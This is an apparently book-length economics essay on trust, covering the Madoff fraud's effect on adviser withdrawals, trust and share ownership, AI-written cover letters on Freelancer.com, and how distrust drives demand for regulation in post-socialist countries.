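The loss of trust seems to have spread through the same circles. Withdrawals were concentrated in states that had both many victims and a large Jewish population. Bank deposits grew about 5% more than expected in postal districts where a victim lived and almost 3% more in districts within ten miles of one. Districts farther away had no extra growth. The whole country had seen the news, so knowing a victim, or knowing someone who did, probably mattered more than reading about the case. But this comparison would miss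 any alarm that the news spread evenly across the country.

### Comparing places with more and fewer victims

In February 2009 a bankruptcy court released the list of Madoff's clients. Gurun and colleagues removed duplicates, which left 10,276 names at 5,907 addresses, and mapped the addresses. They also collected data on bank branch deposits and the yearly filings of 3,951 investment advisers, the firms that manage money for clients.

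Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in two groups. Suppose the assets of advisers near victims grow by 12% after the fraud is exposed, while those of other advisers grow by 19%. If the two groups had been growing at the same rate before, the gap of seven percentage points is the estimated effect of the fraud. The financial crisis does not distort this estimate as long as it affected both groups equally.

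Something other than the fraud may have caused the effect. Florida, for instance, had several hundred victims but also an unusually bad housing crash. The researchers therefore compared advisers within the same state and adjusted for clients' age, income and wealth. They also compared advisers in the same county whose clients lived in different states. The effect persisted in each test.

### Where the money went

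Advisers whose office districts averaged at least one victim ended up managing about 6.7% less money than they otherwise would have. Gurun and colleagues calculated the national total by applying their estimate to every adviser according to how many victims lived in its clients' states. The result was $363 billion, roughly 5% of all the money these advisers managed.

Other versions of the calculation give between $318 billion and $430 billion, but the uncertainty is larger than that range. The regression gives small advisers as much weight as large ones, although the total depends mostly on the largest. If the largest advisers' clients reacted less than most, the total is too high.

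About $97 billion, or 27% of the withdrawals, appears to have gone into bank deposits. The data don't track individual savers or show where the rest of the money went. Stoffman told Newswise that the money probably earned less as cash than it would have in riskier assets.

An adviser normally had a 2.7% chance of going out of business in 2009 or 2010, and one standard deviation more exposure to victims raised that chance by 1.2 percentage points, or 44%. The closures were concentrated among advisers that ran private funds, such as hedge funds, the firms most like Madoff's. Investors had not put the money back by 2012, four years after the fraud came to light.

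### Which advisers kept their clients

Advisers who also offered financial planning, such as help with saving for retirement, lost far fewer assets. Offering planning offset roughly three quarters of the effect of having clients near victims. Gurun and colleagues argue that these advisers had built trust through personal contact, so their clients stayed even if they had lost faith in regulators.

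Whether an adviser could steal made less difference. An adviser has custody when it holds its clients' money or has the power to take it, as Madoff's firm did. In a draft of the paper, Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2016) reported that advisers with custody had larger withdrawals. The published estimate points the same way but could easily be due to chance, and the claim no longer appears in the abstract. The researchers suggest that clients may not understand why custody matters.

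So clients seem to have judged advisers by how well they knew them, as many of Madoff's victims had judged him, even though giving planning advice doesn't make it any harder for an adviser to steal.

### Lost trust or lost wealth

Most of the withdrawn money must have belonged to people whom Madoff had not robbed. Gurun and colleagues excluded every firm alleged to have invested with him, and calculate that the victims' losses can explain less than 5% of the withdrawals. This matters because people who have just lost their savings withdraw money out of need, whatever they think of their adviser.

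These people might simply have been more nervous investors, since Madoff sought out older and wealthier clients. To check, the researchers repeated the test for each year from 2002 to 2012. Places with many victims showed no unusual withdrawals before the fraud came to light, even during the stock market fall of 2002, so a lasting difference in temperament is an unlikely explanation.

The study infers the loss of trust from behaviour, but the researchers also cite survey evidence that trust fell more in areas the fraud hit harder. In Gallup polls, they found that confidence in the criminal justice system also fell more in those areas, though only among people with degrees or higher incomes. Both results concern trust in institutions. Nobody seems to have asked people living near Madoff's victims whether most people can be trusted, so the case shows only what happens when people come to doubt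 one industry.

### How a small fear keeps an investor out

Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2008) explain in *Trusting the Stock Market* why even a slight fear of fraud can matter so much. Suppose an investor has €1,000. Government bonds pay a guaranteed 5%, which would give her €1,050 after a year. Shares return 12% on average, but she fears that a company or broker might steal everything she invests.

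If she puts the chance of theft at 5%, shares are worth 0.95 × 1,120 = €1,064 to her on average, so she buys some. At 7% they are worth 0.93 × 1,120 = €1,042, less than the €1,050 from bonds, so she buys none. Shares and bonds are worth the same to her when the chance of theft is 70 ÷ 1,120, or 6.25%.

The 12% and 5% are average American returns since the Second World War. If the gap were narrower, such as 8% on shares and 4% on bonds, she would stay out of shares once she thought the chance of theft was above 3.7%. Costs of getting started, such as the time to learn about shares, also lower this limit. Guiso and colleagues added a small entry cost and a moderate dislike of risk to their original example.

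| Perceived chance of losing everything | Share of wealth she puts in stocks | Wealth at which buying stocks becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.9% | 1.0 (baseline) |
| 0.5% | 35.6% | 1.5 times the baseline |
| 1% | 28.5% | 2.0 times |
| 2% | 15.2% | 4.9 times |
| 3% | none | never |

In this version, an investor whose fear rises from 1% to 2% cuts her shareholding by almost half. Advisers near Madoff's victims lost only about 7% of their assets. If their clients' fear had started at 1%, that loss would fit either an average rise of about a fifth of a percentage point or a few very frightened clients leaving altogether.

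An annual 3% chance of total loss sounds far too pessimistic for the American stock market. Guiso and colleagues reply that much fraud goes undetected, and that a distrustful person has no reason to believe the official record of past returns. They compare her to someone watching a three-card game in the street, who sees other people win and still suspects a trick. Synthetic media could strengthen this suspicion by making records and testimonials easier to fake.

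### Shares, cheques and family loans

The theory fits what Guiso and colleagues found in a 2003 survey of Dutch households. People who said most people can be trusted were more likely to own shares, by a margin equal to half the average ownership rate. Distrust was nearly as common among the rich as among the poor, which helps explain why many wealthy people own no shares.

Trusting people might simply be more willing to take risks. To separate the two traits, the researchers looked at how many different stocks people held. Someone who dislikes risk should spread her money over more companies, but someone who fears being cheated will usually hold fewer, because in the model each purchase costs something and may turn out to be a fraud. Trusting Dutch investors held more stocks, which willingness to take risks alone would not predict.

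The differences between countries are much larger. In 2003, 66% of Swedish households owned shares directly or through funds, compared with 8% in Italy. Even among the richest quarter of households, the figures were 93% and 28%. Pension systems and taxes must account for some of that gap, but the link between trust and share ownership across countries remained after the researchers adjusted for the quality of law enforcement.

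Distrustful people still save and borrow, but they rely more on cash and on loans from friends and relatives. *The Role of Social Capital in Financial Development* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2004) used Bank of Italy surveys of about 32,000 households between 1989 and 1995. It ranked how civic Italy's provinces were by turnout in referendums, where people have no legal or financial incentive to vote. Compared with similar households in the least civic province, those in the most civic one were 17 percentage points more likely to use cheques, kept 27 points less of their financial wealth in cash, and were 3 points less likely to owe money to friends or relatives. The last difference is large because only 3% of all households had such a loan.

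Some of this reflects other contrasts between northern and southern Italy. Once the researchers allowed for those, the difference in cash fell to 15 points and in cheques to 13. Households in civic provinces also held more shares, but that estimate became much less certain with the same adjustment. Referendum turnout, like blood donation, is an indirect measure of trust. When the researchers used survey answers about trusting other Italians instead of turnout, the effect on cheques was about 30% smaller.

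People who had moved to another province still behaved partly like people in the province where they were born, and birthplace accounted for roughly a third of the overall effect. Financial caution evidently outlasts the surroundings that produced it, which may be one reason money withdrawn from advisers after 2008 did not return. The effects were also stronger where courts were slower and among people with less schooling.

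### Custodians and surprise audits

Madoff's firm held its clients' assets itself, so clients had no independent records to compare with his statements. In December 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator that had failed to catch him, tightened its rules for advisers with custody of client assets. A bank, broker or other approved custodian had to send account statements directly to clients, so that clients could spot false ones from the adviser. An independent accountant had to make an unannounced visit once a year to check that the assets existed. If the adviser or a related company acted as the custodian, an accountant also had to report on its internal controls. The SEC encouraged advisers to use independent custodians but did not require them to.

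The SEC introduced surprise audits as a safeguard in 1962. In 2003, it exempted advisers from them if their custodians sent statements directly to clients.

The SEC (2010) expected the audits to cost about $60 million a year and the control reports another $63 million. Advisers had custody of more than $14 trillion in 2013, so together these cost less than $10 a year per $1 million in custody. This estimate leaves out most of the staff time, and the audits covered only part of the $14 trillion.

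*Investment Advisers* (2013), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists actual fees of $3,500 to $31,000 for surprise audits at 12 advisers, none of them among the very largest. Accountants told the GAO that control reports cost between $25,000 and $500,000.

Only 1,321 of the 4,446 advisers with custody of client assets faced surprise audits, according to InvestmentNews' *No surprise exams for most SEC advisers* (2013). Many of the others ran pooled funds, such as hedge funds, which could have their accounts audited every year instead.

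These substitutes for trust seem cheap compared with the cost of distrust. If the $97 billion that moved into banks earned four percentage points less there, savers gave up almost $4 billion a year, though part of that lost return was compensation for risk they no longer took. But the new rules took effect in March 2010, and the withdrawals had not reversed by 2012. Safeguards that clients don't notice or understand may prevent theft without restoring trust.

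### What AI-enabled fraud could do to savings

A wave of AI-enabled investment fraud would probably also push savings towards institutions that can guarantee them. American savers knew that the government insured bank deposits up to a limit, so they did not have to judge whether their banker was honest. People would still save, but companies that need risk capital would find it harder to raise, which is one way distrust could slow growth.

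A general loss of trust might have only a small effect on share ownership. Suppose 24% of households own shares, as in the Netherlands in 2003, and generalized trust falls by a plausible five percentage points. If the Dutch relationship is causal, ownership would fall by about 0.6 percentage points. The Madoff case suggests that a direct loss of trust in finance could do more damage within a year or two.

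AI fraud also differs from Madoff's in ways that could make the reaction weaker or stronger. Madoff was a respected insider, so his crime gave people reason to doubt other insiders. They have less reason to doubt insiders when a fraudster impersonates an honest adviser. Victims of online fraud may live far from one another, so fewer people would know several of them. But fraudsters can now fake the personal attention that kept clients loyal in 2009. They can also forge a custodian's statement, so a client would have to contact the custodian independently to check it.

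Banks may also be a less safe place for savings than they were in 2008. Deposit insurance pays out when a bank fails, but it does not cover a customer who sends her savings to a criminal because a cloned voice on the phone sounded like someone she knew. If AI fraud mainly targets payments, savers will need protection for their transfers as well as their deposits.

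## Freelancer.com: contracting after AI made applications cheap to write

Freelancer.com is a website where employers hire strangers, often on another continent, for small jobs such as building a web page. Until late 2022, applicants could show skill and effort by writing a letter tailored to the job. AI now writes such letters in seconds, and employers give them much less weight. Employers still hire strangers at almost the same rate, but the change has mainly hurt able workers, especially those without a track record.

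### Why an expensive letter was informative

A costly signal is an action that shows quality because people who lack that quality find it too hard or expensive to imitate. The economist Michael Spence used the idea in 1973 to explain how employers learn about applicants they have never met.

Suppose the café owner wants a booking page for her website. A good page is worth $200 to her and a poor one $100. Half the programmers who apply are skilled, and they have enough other work that they won't do the job for less than $160. The weaker half would do it for $80. She will pay $180 to someone whose letter shows that they understand the job, and each such letter has a one-in-ten chance of winning the job.

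An able programmer makes $20 if he wins, so the letter is worth $2 to him on average. He knows what the page needs and spends only $1 worth of time writing, so he applies. A weaker programmer would make $100 at that price, so the letter is worth $10 to him. But he would need $15 worth of time to work out what to write, so he doesn't bother. As a result, only able programmers send tailored letters.

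If AI makes tailored letters effortless to write, every applicant sends one. A page from a randomly chosen applicant is worth $150 to her on average, so she won't pay the $160 that an able programmer needs. She hires a weaker one for perhaps $90. That deal creates only $20 of value ($100 − $80), instead of the $40 ($200 − $160) she and an able programmer would have created.

### What employers paid for tailored letters

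The economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert looked for this effect in their working paper *Making Talk Cheap* (November 2025), which Tuck School of Business summarizes in *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* They used Freelancer.com's internal records of about 61,000 programming jobs, with budgets between $30 and $250, from January 2021 to July 2024. The jobs drew 2.7 million applications, each with a price and a short letter. Over 99.9% came from people who had never worked for that employer.

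To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model answer nine questions about each letter. Five were about how far the letter engaged with the particular job, such as whether the writer understood its goal, and these counted double. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English. Scores ran from 0 to 18, and a letter the worker had copied almost word for word from an earlier one received no points for tailoring. In a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

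Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, applicants spent an average of about 90 seconds reading the job post and writing their letter. Employers saw only the letter, not the effort behind it, but applicants who took longer usually wrote better-tailored letters. If they won the job, they were also more likely to finish it with a five-star rating.

Galdin and Silbert then calculated how much an applicant would have to cut their price to raise their chance of winning as much as a better letter did.

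| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score (0–18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut with the same effect as one standard deviation more tailoring | $26 | $15 |
| Price cut with the same effect as one standard deviation more reputation | $28 | $46 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point of tailoring | 1.7 percentage points | none |

The $26 was nearly a quarter of the average winning bid before ChatGPT, which was $113. Employers had good reason to lose interest in tailored letters, since these no longer predicted good work. The letters' scores varied more than before, but the variation no longer reflected effort. Among letters written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer to send scored lower.

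### A simulated market without letters

AI changed programming jobs in other ways at the same time, so comparing the market before and after ChatGPT cannot isolate the effect of losing the signal. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a structural model, a set of equations for how workers choose prices and effort and how employers choose workers, and fitted it to data from before ChatGPT. They used the model to infer, from each worker's price and effort, the worker's ability and the lowest pay the worker would accept, neither of which the employer can see. They then simulated the same market with letters that carried no information.

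In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to need higher pay, though the correlation was only 0.19, so they were hired less often when employers chose more by price. Employers could learn little about ability from the rest of the application, since country, reputation and speed of applying together accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability.

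Total surplus, the value that the deals create for both sides, fell by 1%. Workers' surplus fell by 4%, while employers gained slightly because winning bids fell by 5%, which more than made up for weaker work. The share of jobs filled slipped from 40.9% to 40.2%.

The simulation probably overstates the shift in who got hired in 2024, because it assumes letters had become worthless when employers were still giving them some weight. It also leaves out how workers build a reputation over time, so it doesn't count the later earnings that an able person loses by never getting a first job.

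### The platform's own writing tool

In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave workers on its more expensive subscription plans a button that writes a cover letter from the job description. Employers could not see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, compared workers with and without access, using 5.5 million applications from January to September 2023. They measured how well a letter was tailored to the job post by how many distinctive words the two shared.

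Using the tool raised an applicant's chance of hearing from an employer by 3.6 percentage points, from about 7%. That estimate is uncertain, and the benefit faded after two months, perhaps because employers had learned to recognize the letters. The tool improved weaker writers' letters more than good writers' letters, which narrowed the differences that employers had relied on.

Across the whole market, the link between tailoring and getting a reply fell by 51%, and the link with getting the job fell by 79%, even though only 17% of letters came from the tool. Some of the rest probably came from ChatGPT, but employers must also have given less weight to many letters that people had written themselves. Tailoring still kept about half its link to replies, so the economist Judd Kessler goes too far in Fortune's *Is the cover letter dead?* (2026) when he describes employers as having "stopped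 relying on cover letters".

Employers at first relied only slightly more on past reviews. The link between a worker's review score and getting a reply grew 5% stronger, but the link with getting the job did not change. Galdin and Silbert found a much larger shift towards reputation in data from a year later, so employers may have needed time to adjust. The studies' different methods could also explain part of the gap.

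Both studies measure trust in a signal, not generalized trust, but employers' behaviour suggests that their distrust of letters did not extend to strangers in general. Galdin and Silbert found that the share of jobs that led to a hire was only 3% lower after ChatGPT, and the completion rate only 1% lower. Employers could keep hiring partly because the platform handles payments and publishes ratings. Someone who receives an equally polished letter outside such a platform has less protection.

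### Upwork and the Dutch recruiters

AI can also make genuine qualifications matter less. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied 49,610 workers on Upwork, a similar platform, who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They used each worker's profile and hourly rate to predict how much work that person won, then calculated how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction.

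After ChatGPT's release, the contribution of skills, credentials and reputation fell by about 7.8% in the work most exposed to AI, compared with unexposed work. The contribution of price rose by about 1.1%. Both changes were largest towards the end of the period. But the profiles all date from March 2026, so Siddiq and Zhang could not see exactly what clients saw when hiring.

Their explanation is that AI evens out the quality of the work itself, so clients care less about who does it. If that is right, part of the shift towards choosing on price does not come from distrust. The café owner doesn't need to identify the best programmer if any of them can build a decent booking page with AI.

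The evidence suggests smaller effects for conventional jobs. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 Dutch university students write to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC, in spring 2024. A randomly chosen group was allowed to use ChatGPT. Recruiters who didn't know about the experiment rated that group's letters 0.22 standard deviations higher, but were not reliably more willing to interview the writers. ChatGPT had mostly improved the openings and closings, while recruiters cared more about clarity and the applicant's reasons for wanting the job.

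The weakest letters improved most, so letters still became less informative. In a second experiment, 401 recruiters were no better than chance at spotting AI help. When told which letters had it, they became more interested in the best letters written without it. Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate that AI letters make job matching up to 0.8% less efficient.

The experiment had only 137 students, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on interviews. The students also used ChatGPT 3.5, which is far weaker than current models. In SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, Niccolò Zaccaria, one of the researchers, calls the results conservative for that reason.

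*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that AI can either increase or reduce evaluators' mistakes. AI would help evaluators if it improved experts' applications more than bluffers', but on Freelancer.com and in the Dutch experiment the weaker writers gained more.

### Suspicion of honest authors

An honest seller can suffer when buyers suspect AI and have no good way to check. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. About 4.4% of the reviews suggested that AI had written the book. The share was 5.7% for gardening books and 35% for books about generative AI, though the latter is only 13 of 37 reviews.

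Some reviewers had solid reasons for their accusations, such as an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Dibia cites experiments in which people could tell AI text from human text only 50% to 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. People who use AI every day are much better at recognizing it, but reviewers who went by style alone have probably wrongly accused some human authors.

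Dibia could not establish who had written the books, so nobody knows how many accusations were false. Suspicion looks fairly rare so far. The reviews were critical ones, and satisfied readers have less reason to question how a book was made. But star ratings can hide the problem from buyers. The book that drew the most suspicion had 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews blamed AI.

### Tests, interviews and referrals

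Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. On a $110 job, each trial would cost the café owner $11. If she tried three programmers and kept one, she would spend $22, a fifth of the job's price, on work she couldn't use. That is a substantial transaction cost, but the trial shows her how the programmer works. It doesn't matter whether he uses AI in the trial, so long as he can use it for the rest of the job.

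Interviews are harder to justify for small jobs. Employers in Galdin and Silbert's later data seriously considered about 17 applications per job, so talking to each applicant for ten minutes would take nearly three hours. AI may reduce the time employers spend on this. BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market* describes an experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel in which 70,000 job applicants were each interviewed by either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and 17% more applicants were still in the job after 30 days.

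Applicants can also get help from AI during a remote interview or test. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) cites an experiment at a British university in which markers caught almost none of the exam answers written by AI and gave them higher grades than real students' answers. An employer who wants to know what someone can do without help needs to supervise the test.

Even supervised tests can backfire in the theoretical model presented in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026). A company that sells AI writing help adjusts its product and prices to how much employers test. With little testing, it may earn most from able applicants, who need ever more impressive letters to stand out. If employers have to test somewhat more, the company may earn more by helping weaker applicants match the able ones, and employers then learn less than before. Enough testing solves the problem,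 because weaker applicants can no longer keep up however good their letters are. Nobody has yet tested the model against data.

Referrals avoid most of this expense. The café owner can hire the programmer who built a friend's website, on the friend's recommendation. This relies on particularized trust, which doesn't help a good programmer whom none of her friends know. Personal recommendations can also mislead, as they did many of Madoff's clients.

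### Newcomers without a record

Reviews and referrals help people who have already had work. Galdin and Silbert estimate that even before ChatGPT, employers would pay about $87 more for a highly rated worker than for a newcomer they believed equally able. Able newcomers could make up some of that difference with a good letter. Now that letters count for less and reputation counts for more, they have to offer a lower price instead.

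In the structural model, more than a quarter of workers already appeared willing to pay for the chance to work, which Galdin and Silbert attribute mainly to the value of building a reputation. A student who lives with her parents can take a few badly paid jobs to get reviews, but someone with a family to support may have to give up. Weaker newcomers could even benefit, because employers can no longer identify them by their generic letters.

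Newcomers' share of the applications that employers considered rose from 8% before ChatGPT to 15% afterwards, partly because newcomers sent a larger share of all applications. These figures don't separate able newcomers from weak ones, so the able ones may still be losing work.

A paid trial would let newcomers prove themselves, but an employer with one small job has little reason to fund it, because she pays to find out whether a newcomer is good and every later employer can read the result in her review. An agency that takes a share of a worker's future earnings has more reason to pay for the trial. Siddiq and Zhang cite research by Christopher Stanton and Catherine Thomas showing that intermediaries can help inexperienced workers by certifying them. Employers would then have to trust the agency, which has a reputation to lose if it vouches for bad workers.

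## After socialism: why distrustful societies ask for more regulation

State regulation is the largest institutional substitute for trust. An agency that vouches for a new programmer protects only that programmer's clients, while a licensing law or a food inspector protects everyone who deals with a business. Countries where people trust each other less tend to regulate more, and distrustful people want more state control even when they also distrust the state. A café owner who suspects her milk supplier of cheating may want him inspected, even if she thinks the inspector takes bribes. In *Regulation and Distrust*, Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) explain this with a model in which distrust and regulation increase each other. They tested the model using the end of socialism in Eastern Europe, and the results only partly support it.

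### A village with two stable outcomes

The model divides people into civic ones, who do business honestly, and uncivic ones, who pollute, cheat or sell dangerous goods. Events happen in this order:

1. Parents decide whether to bring up their children to be civic or uncivic.
2. Everyone votes on whether opening a business should require an official's permission.
3. If it does, villagers take turns as officials. They cannot tell who is civic. A civic official fears the harm and refuses everyone, while an uncivic one admits anyone who pays a bribe. Civic applicants won't pay.

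Suppose a village has 100 people whose businesses would each earn between €0 and €100,000, with an average of €50,000. Each uncivic business does €150,000 of harm, spread across the village. An uncivic official makes the most money by asking for a €50,000 bribe, which half of the uncivic applicants can afford.

If only 20 villagers are civic and there are no rules, all 100 businesses open. They earn €5 million, but the 80 uncivic ones do €12 million of harm, so the village loses €7 million. With rules, each uncivic applicant has an 80% chance of meeting an uncivic official and a 50% chance of being able to afford the bribe, so 32 businesses open. They earn €2.4 million and do €4.8 million of harm, so the village loses only €2.4 million. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table.

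| Civic villagers out of 100 | Average gain per person without rules | Average gain per person with rules | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | €50,000 | €0 | No rules |
| 90 | €35,000 | −€375 | No rules |
| 60 | −€10,000 | −€6,000 | Rules |
| 20 | −€70,000 | −€24,000 | Rules |
| 0 | −€100,000 | −€37,500 | Rules |

The village with 20 civic people votes for rules even though every business that opens has paid a bribe. Its people would be even better off if no business opened, so they want more control than they have.

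The vote also affects how parents raise their children. Under the rules in that village, an uncivic child can expect to earn €30,000 more than a civic one, €10,000 from business and €20,000 from bribes, so parents raise uncivic children until nobody is civic. Without rules there are no bribes to collect, and civic people by assumption earn slightly more, so parents raise civic children until everyone is civic. The tipping point in this example is about 63 civic villagers. The village ends up with high trust and no rules if it starts above that number, and with low trust and heavy rules if it starts below.

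These assumptions are extreme. Real officials can inspect a kitchen or fine a polluter, which stops some of the harm without closing honest businesses. The model is more useful for explaining why a society might get stuck than for estimating what regulation costs.

### Distrust and rules in 57 countries

Aghion and colleagues measured regulation mainly by the number of steps needed to open a business legally in 1999. Across 57 countries, distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps. Among countries with similar income, schooling and population, ten percentage points more distrust was associated with about 15% more steps. In a 2009 version of the paper, they also found more price controls and stricter minimum-wage laws in less trusting countries.

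Finland, Norway and Sweden are exceptions, with rigid employment rules despite high trust. The link between trust and business rules also disappears among poor countries. Aghion and colleagues attribute this partly to former socialist countries, which had light rules and high distrust. They think these countries had not yet settled into either stable outcome.

Public support for regulation follows a similar pattern. In surveys from the 1990s, about 92% of Russians and 78% of Spaniards said the government should control wages by law, compared with less than half of people in English-speaking and Nordic countries.

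Comparing people within the same country is more informative, because they live under the same national rules. In a 2006 survey of 28 former socialist countries, people who distrusted others were four percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy may be preferable to a market one. People who distrusted the government were also more likely to say so, by three points. The model is meant to explain this paradox, but the evidence for it is less consistent elsewhere. In the World Values Survey, people with no confidence in civil servants were not reliably keener on the government taking more responsibility.

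*Trust and Regulation* (Pinotti, 2009) found a similar link among 37,222 people in 32 European countries. Trusting people had about 15% lower odds of wanting more state control of firms than distrustful people in the same country. If half of distrustful people wanted more control, about 46% of trusting people would. Among countries at the same income level, this gap was larger where officials were less corrupt and the government was more effective. Distrustful people may tolerate a bad state, but they seem to want regulation more when the state can regulate properly.

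### What happened when the controls went

Socialist governments had banned nearly all private business. The model represents this as a village where nobody may open a business, so the average gain is zero. When the ban ends in a village with 20 civic people, the 32 businesses that open by bribing officials leave villagers €24,000 worse off on average. Corruption rises because officials can now sell permission to open a business, and people want the old controls back. Parents see that bribery is profitable, so trust falls as their children grow up.

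As socialism was ending in Eastern Europe around 1990, distrust of other people was about 17 points higher in socialist countries than in the OECD. Aghion and colleagues compared how attitudes in the two groups changed between surveys taken around 1990 and 2000.

| Prediction | What the data showed |
|---|---|
| Output falls | It fell at first in every transition economy |
| Corruption rises | 81% of households said in 2006 that it had risen since 1989; the share who thought taking a bribe could be justified rose 7.7 points more than in the OECD |
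| People want more control | The view that competition is harmful rose 0.49 points more than in the OECD on a ten-point scale; support for state ownership rose 0.47 points more |
| Trust falls | Distrust of other people rose 2.5 percentage points more than in the OECD, which could be chance |

The fall in output only weakly supports the model, because other causes could easily have produced it. Olivier Blanchard and Michael Kremer argued in 1997 that many socialist factories had depended on a single supplier. Once planners stopped giving orders, suppliers and buyers had to bargain, and one failed deal could halt a chain of production. Trade between the socialist countries collapsed at about the same time. More trust would have made the bargaining easier, but output would probably have fallen anyway. The model also subtracts harm such as pollution from output, while official statistics mostly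 do not.

The evidence on corruption is stronger, though it relies on people's memories and opinions. The 2006 survey asked whether there was less corruption than in 1989, so some of the 81% may have meant that nothing had changed. Most people reported an increase in every country surveyed except Belarus and Georgia. Belarus had kept much of its economy in state hands, which fits the model. Georgia fits the model badly, because it cut back licences and cracked down on bribery after its 2003 revolution. A low-trust country can apparently loosen its rules without more corruption if it also punishes corrupt officials.

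People did come to want more control, although the result for state ownership is only borderline significant. The change could reflect hardship more than fear of dishonest businesses. Aghion and colleagues tested this by adding unemployment, growth and inequality to their analysis, but none explained the change as well as living in a former socialist country did. Other things these countries had in common, such as the sudden loss of job security, could still explain it.

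The prediction about trust matters most to the theory but has the weakest support. Aghion and colleagues write that their findings confirm all the predictions, but the overall rise in distrust of strangers was too small to distinguish from zero. Distrust of civil servants clearly rose, by 12.5 points relative to the OECD, but that reflects trust in institutions rather than in strangers.

Their best evidence comes from comparing generations. Relative to people over 65, distrust among 16- to 24-year-olds rose 6.2 points more in transition countries than in the OECD. If nostalgia for socialism had been the cause, older people should have lost the most trust. Support for state ownership did rise more among older people, as the model predicts for those too old to profit from the new markets.

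### Which way the effect runs

A chapter in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulation and Economic Opportunity* (2021) objects that Aghion and colleagues could not test whether distrust and regulation cause each other, and relied on comparing countries at one point in time. The criticism overlooks their surveys of individuals and the transition data, but the problem of causation is real. Heavy rules could create distrust by giving officials more chances to demand bribes. Legal traditions could also explain both, since countries whose law derives from France's tend to have more rules and less trust.

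The comparisons within countries suggest that distrust increases the demand for rules, but the evidence that regulation reduces trust is weaker. East Germans had reasons for distrust unrelated to business licences, including the Stasi's informers. In Denmark, confidence in state institutions seems to have made people more trusting. The quality of regulation probably affects trust more than the amount does.

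### Whether the rules do any good

Some economists see regulation mainly as a way for officials and established firms to enrich themselves. They cite a 2002 study by Simeon Djankov and colleagues, which found that countries requiring more steps to open a business had larger shadow economies and, less clearly, more water pollution. If the rules prevented harm, heavily regulated countries should not have more of it.

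Pinotti replies that distrustful societies may have both more harm and more rules because more people there behave badly, so the correlation doesn't show that rules cause harm. When he compared countries with similar levels of trust, those with more rules no longer had larger shadow economies, and they had less water pollution.

As a second check, he used only the differences in regulation predicted by a country's population size, which in his data is unrelated to trust. The estimate for pollution again pointed towards less harm, but it was too imprecise to show that rules help. The published version, *Trust, Regulation and Market Failures* (Pinotti, 2012), concludes more cautiously that regulation is no longer associated with worse outcomes once trust is taken into account. Williamson, Cline and Xiong likewise attribute inefficient markets more to lack of trust than to business regulation.

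Pinotti and Aghion agree that distrust creates demand for rules and that the rules are costly. But if Pinotti is right, a low-trust country that scraps its rules may get more of the harm those rules were preventing, unless it first finds another way to deal with cheats, such as faster courts. Brazil's notaries and strict electoral rules may therefore be worth having even if they are expensive.

### If fakes make honest people look dishonest

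In Aghion's model, people judge one another correctly. AI fakes could lower trust without making anyone less honest, and then voters might choose rules they don't need. Suppose 90 of the 100 villagers are civic, but after years of seeing fraud online they believe only 60 are. They vote for rules, expecting to cut their losses from €10,000 each to €6,000. In fact they give up gains of €35,000 each, mostly because honest businesses never open.

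The mistaken belief could even come true. Once the rules exist, an uncivic child can expect to earn about €3,750 more than a civic one, even when 90 villagers are civic. Parents who notice this may start raising uncivic children.

A real loss of trust would probably be much smaller than the one in this example. In Aghion's cross-country data, countries with five points less trust require about 7% more steps to open a business, which is less than one extra step in a country that requires ten. The survey of individuals implies an even smaller effect on public opinion. If 5 in every 100 people became distrustful, and each became four percentage points more likely to favour planning, support for planning would rise by 0.2 percentage points.

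Fear of the fakes themselves could increase demand for rules much faster, without any change in generalized trust. Demand is already high. Verasight's *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support* (2025) reports that 71% of Americans favoured mandatory labels on AI-generated content and 6% opposed them. Osna.fm's *Survey Shows German Public Demands Strict Action Against AI Deepfakes and Misinformation* reports that 92% of respondents to a May 2026 poll in Germany wanted stricter supervision of technology companies and penalties for those that fail to remove manipulated content. A campaign group commissioned the German poll, so its wording may have encouraged agreement.

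### Support for AI rules, by trust

No published survey appears to break down support for rules on AI-generated content by generalized trust. The closest evidence is about trust in institutions, and it is mixed.

*Support for deepfake regulation* (Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta, 2025) surveyed 1,361 people in Switzerland in September 2023. People with more trust in politics and journalism were slightly more in favour of regulating deepfakes, but only by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale for each extra point of trust. Support depended much more on how risky people thought deepfakes were for the media and the economy.

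Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, asked 1,099 Americans in 2023 about slowing down or banning advanced AI. Among people with equal trust in AI companies and AI systems, those who trusted the government more were more supportive of restrictions. But people who trust the government usually trust the companies too, and the relationship disappeared when the analysis didn't adjust for trust in companies and AI systems. On the simplest question about trust in government, it even reversed, with distrustful people wanting more restrictions. Support for restrictions seems to depend on whether people trust the government more than the companies. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a 2015 study by Hans Pitlik and Ludek Kouba that reached the same conclusion about regulation in general.

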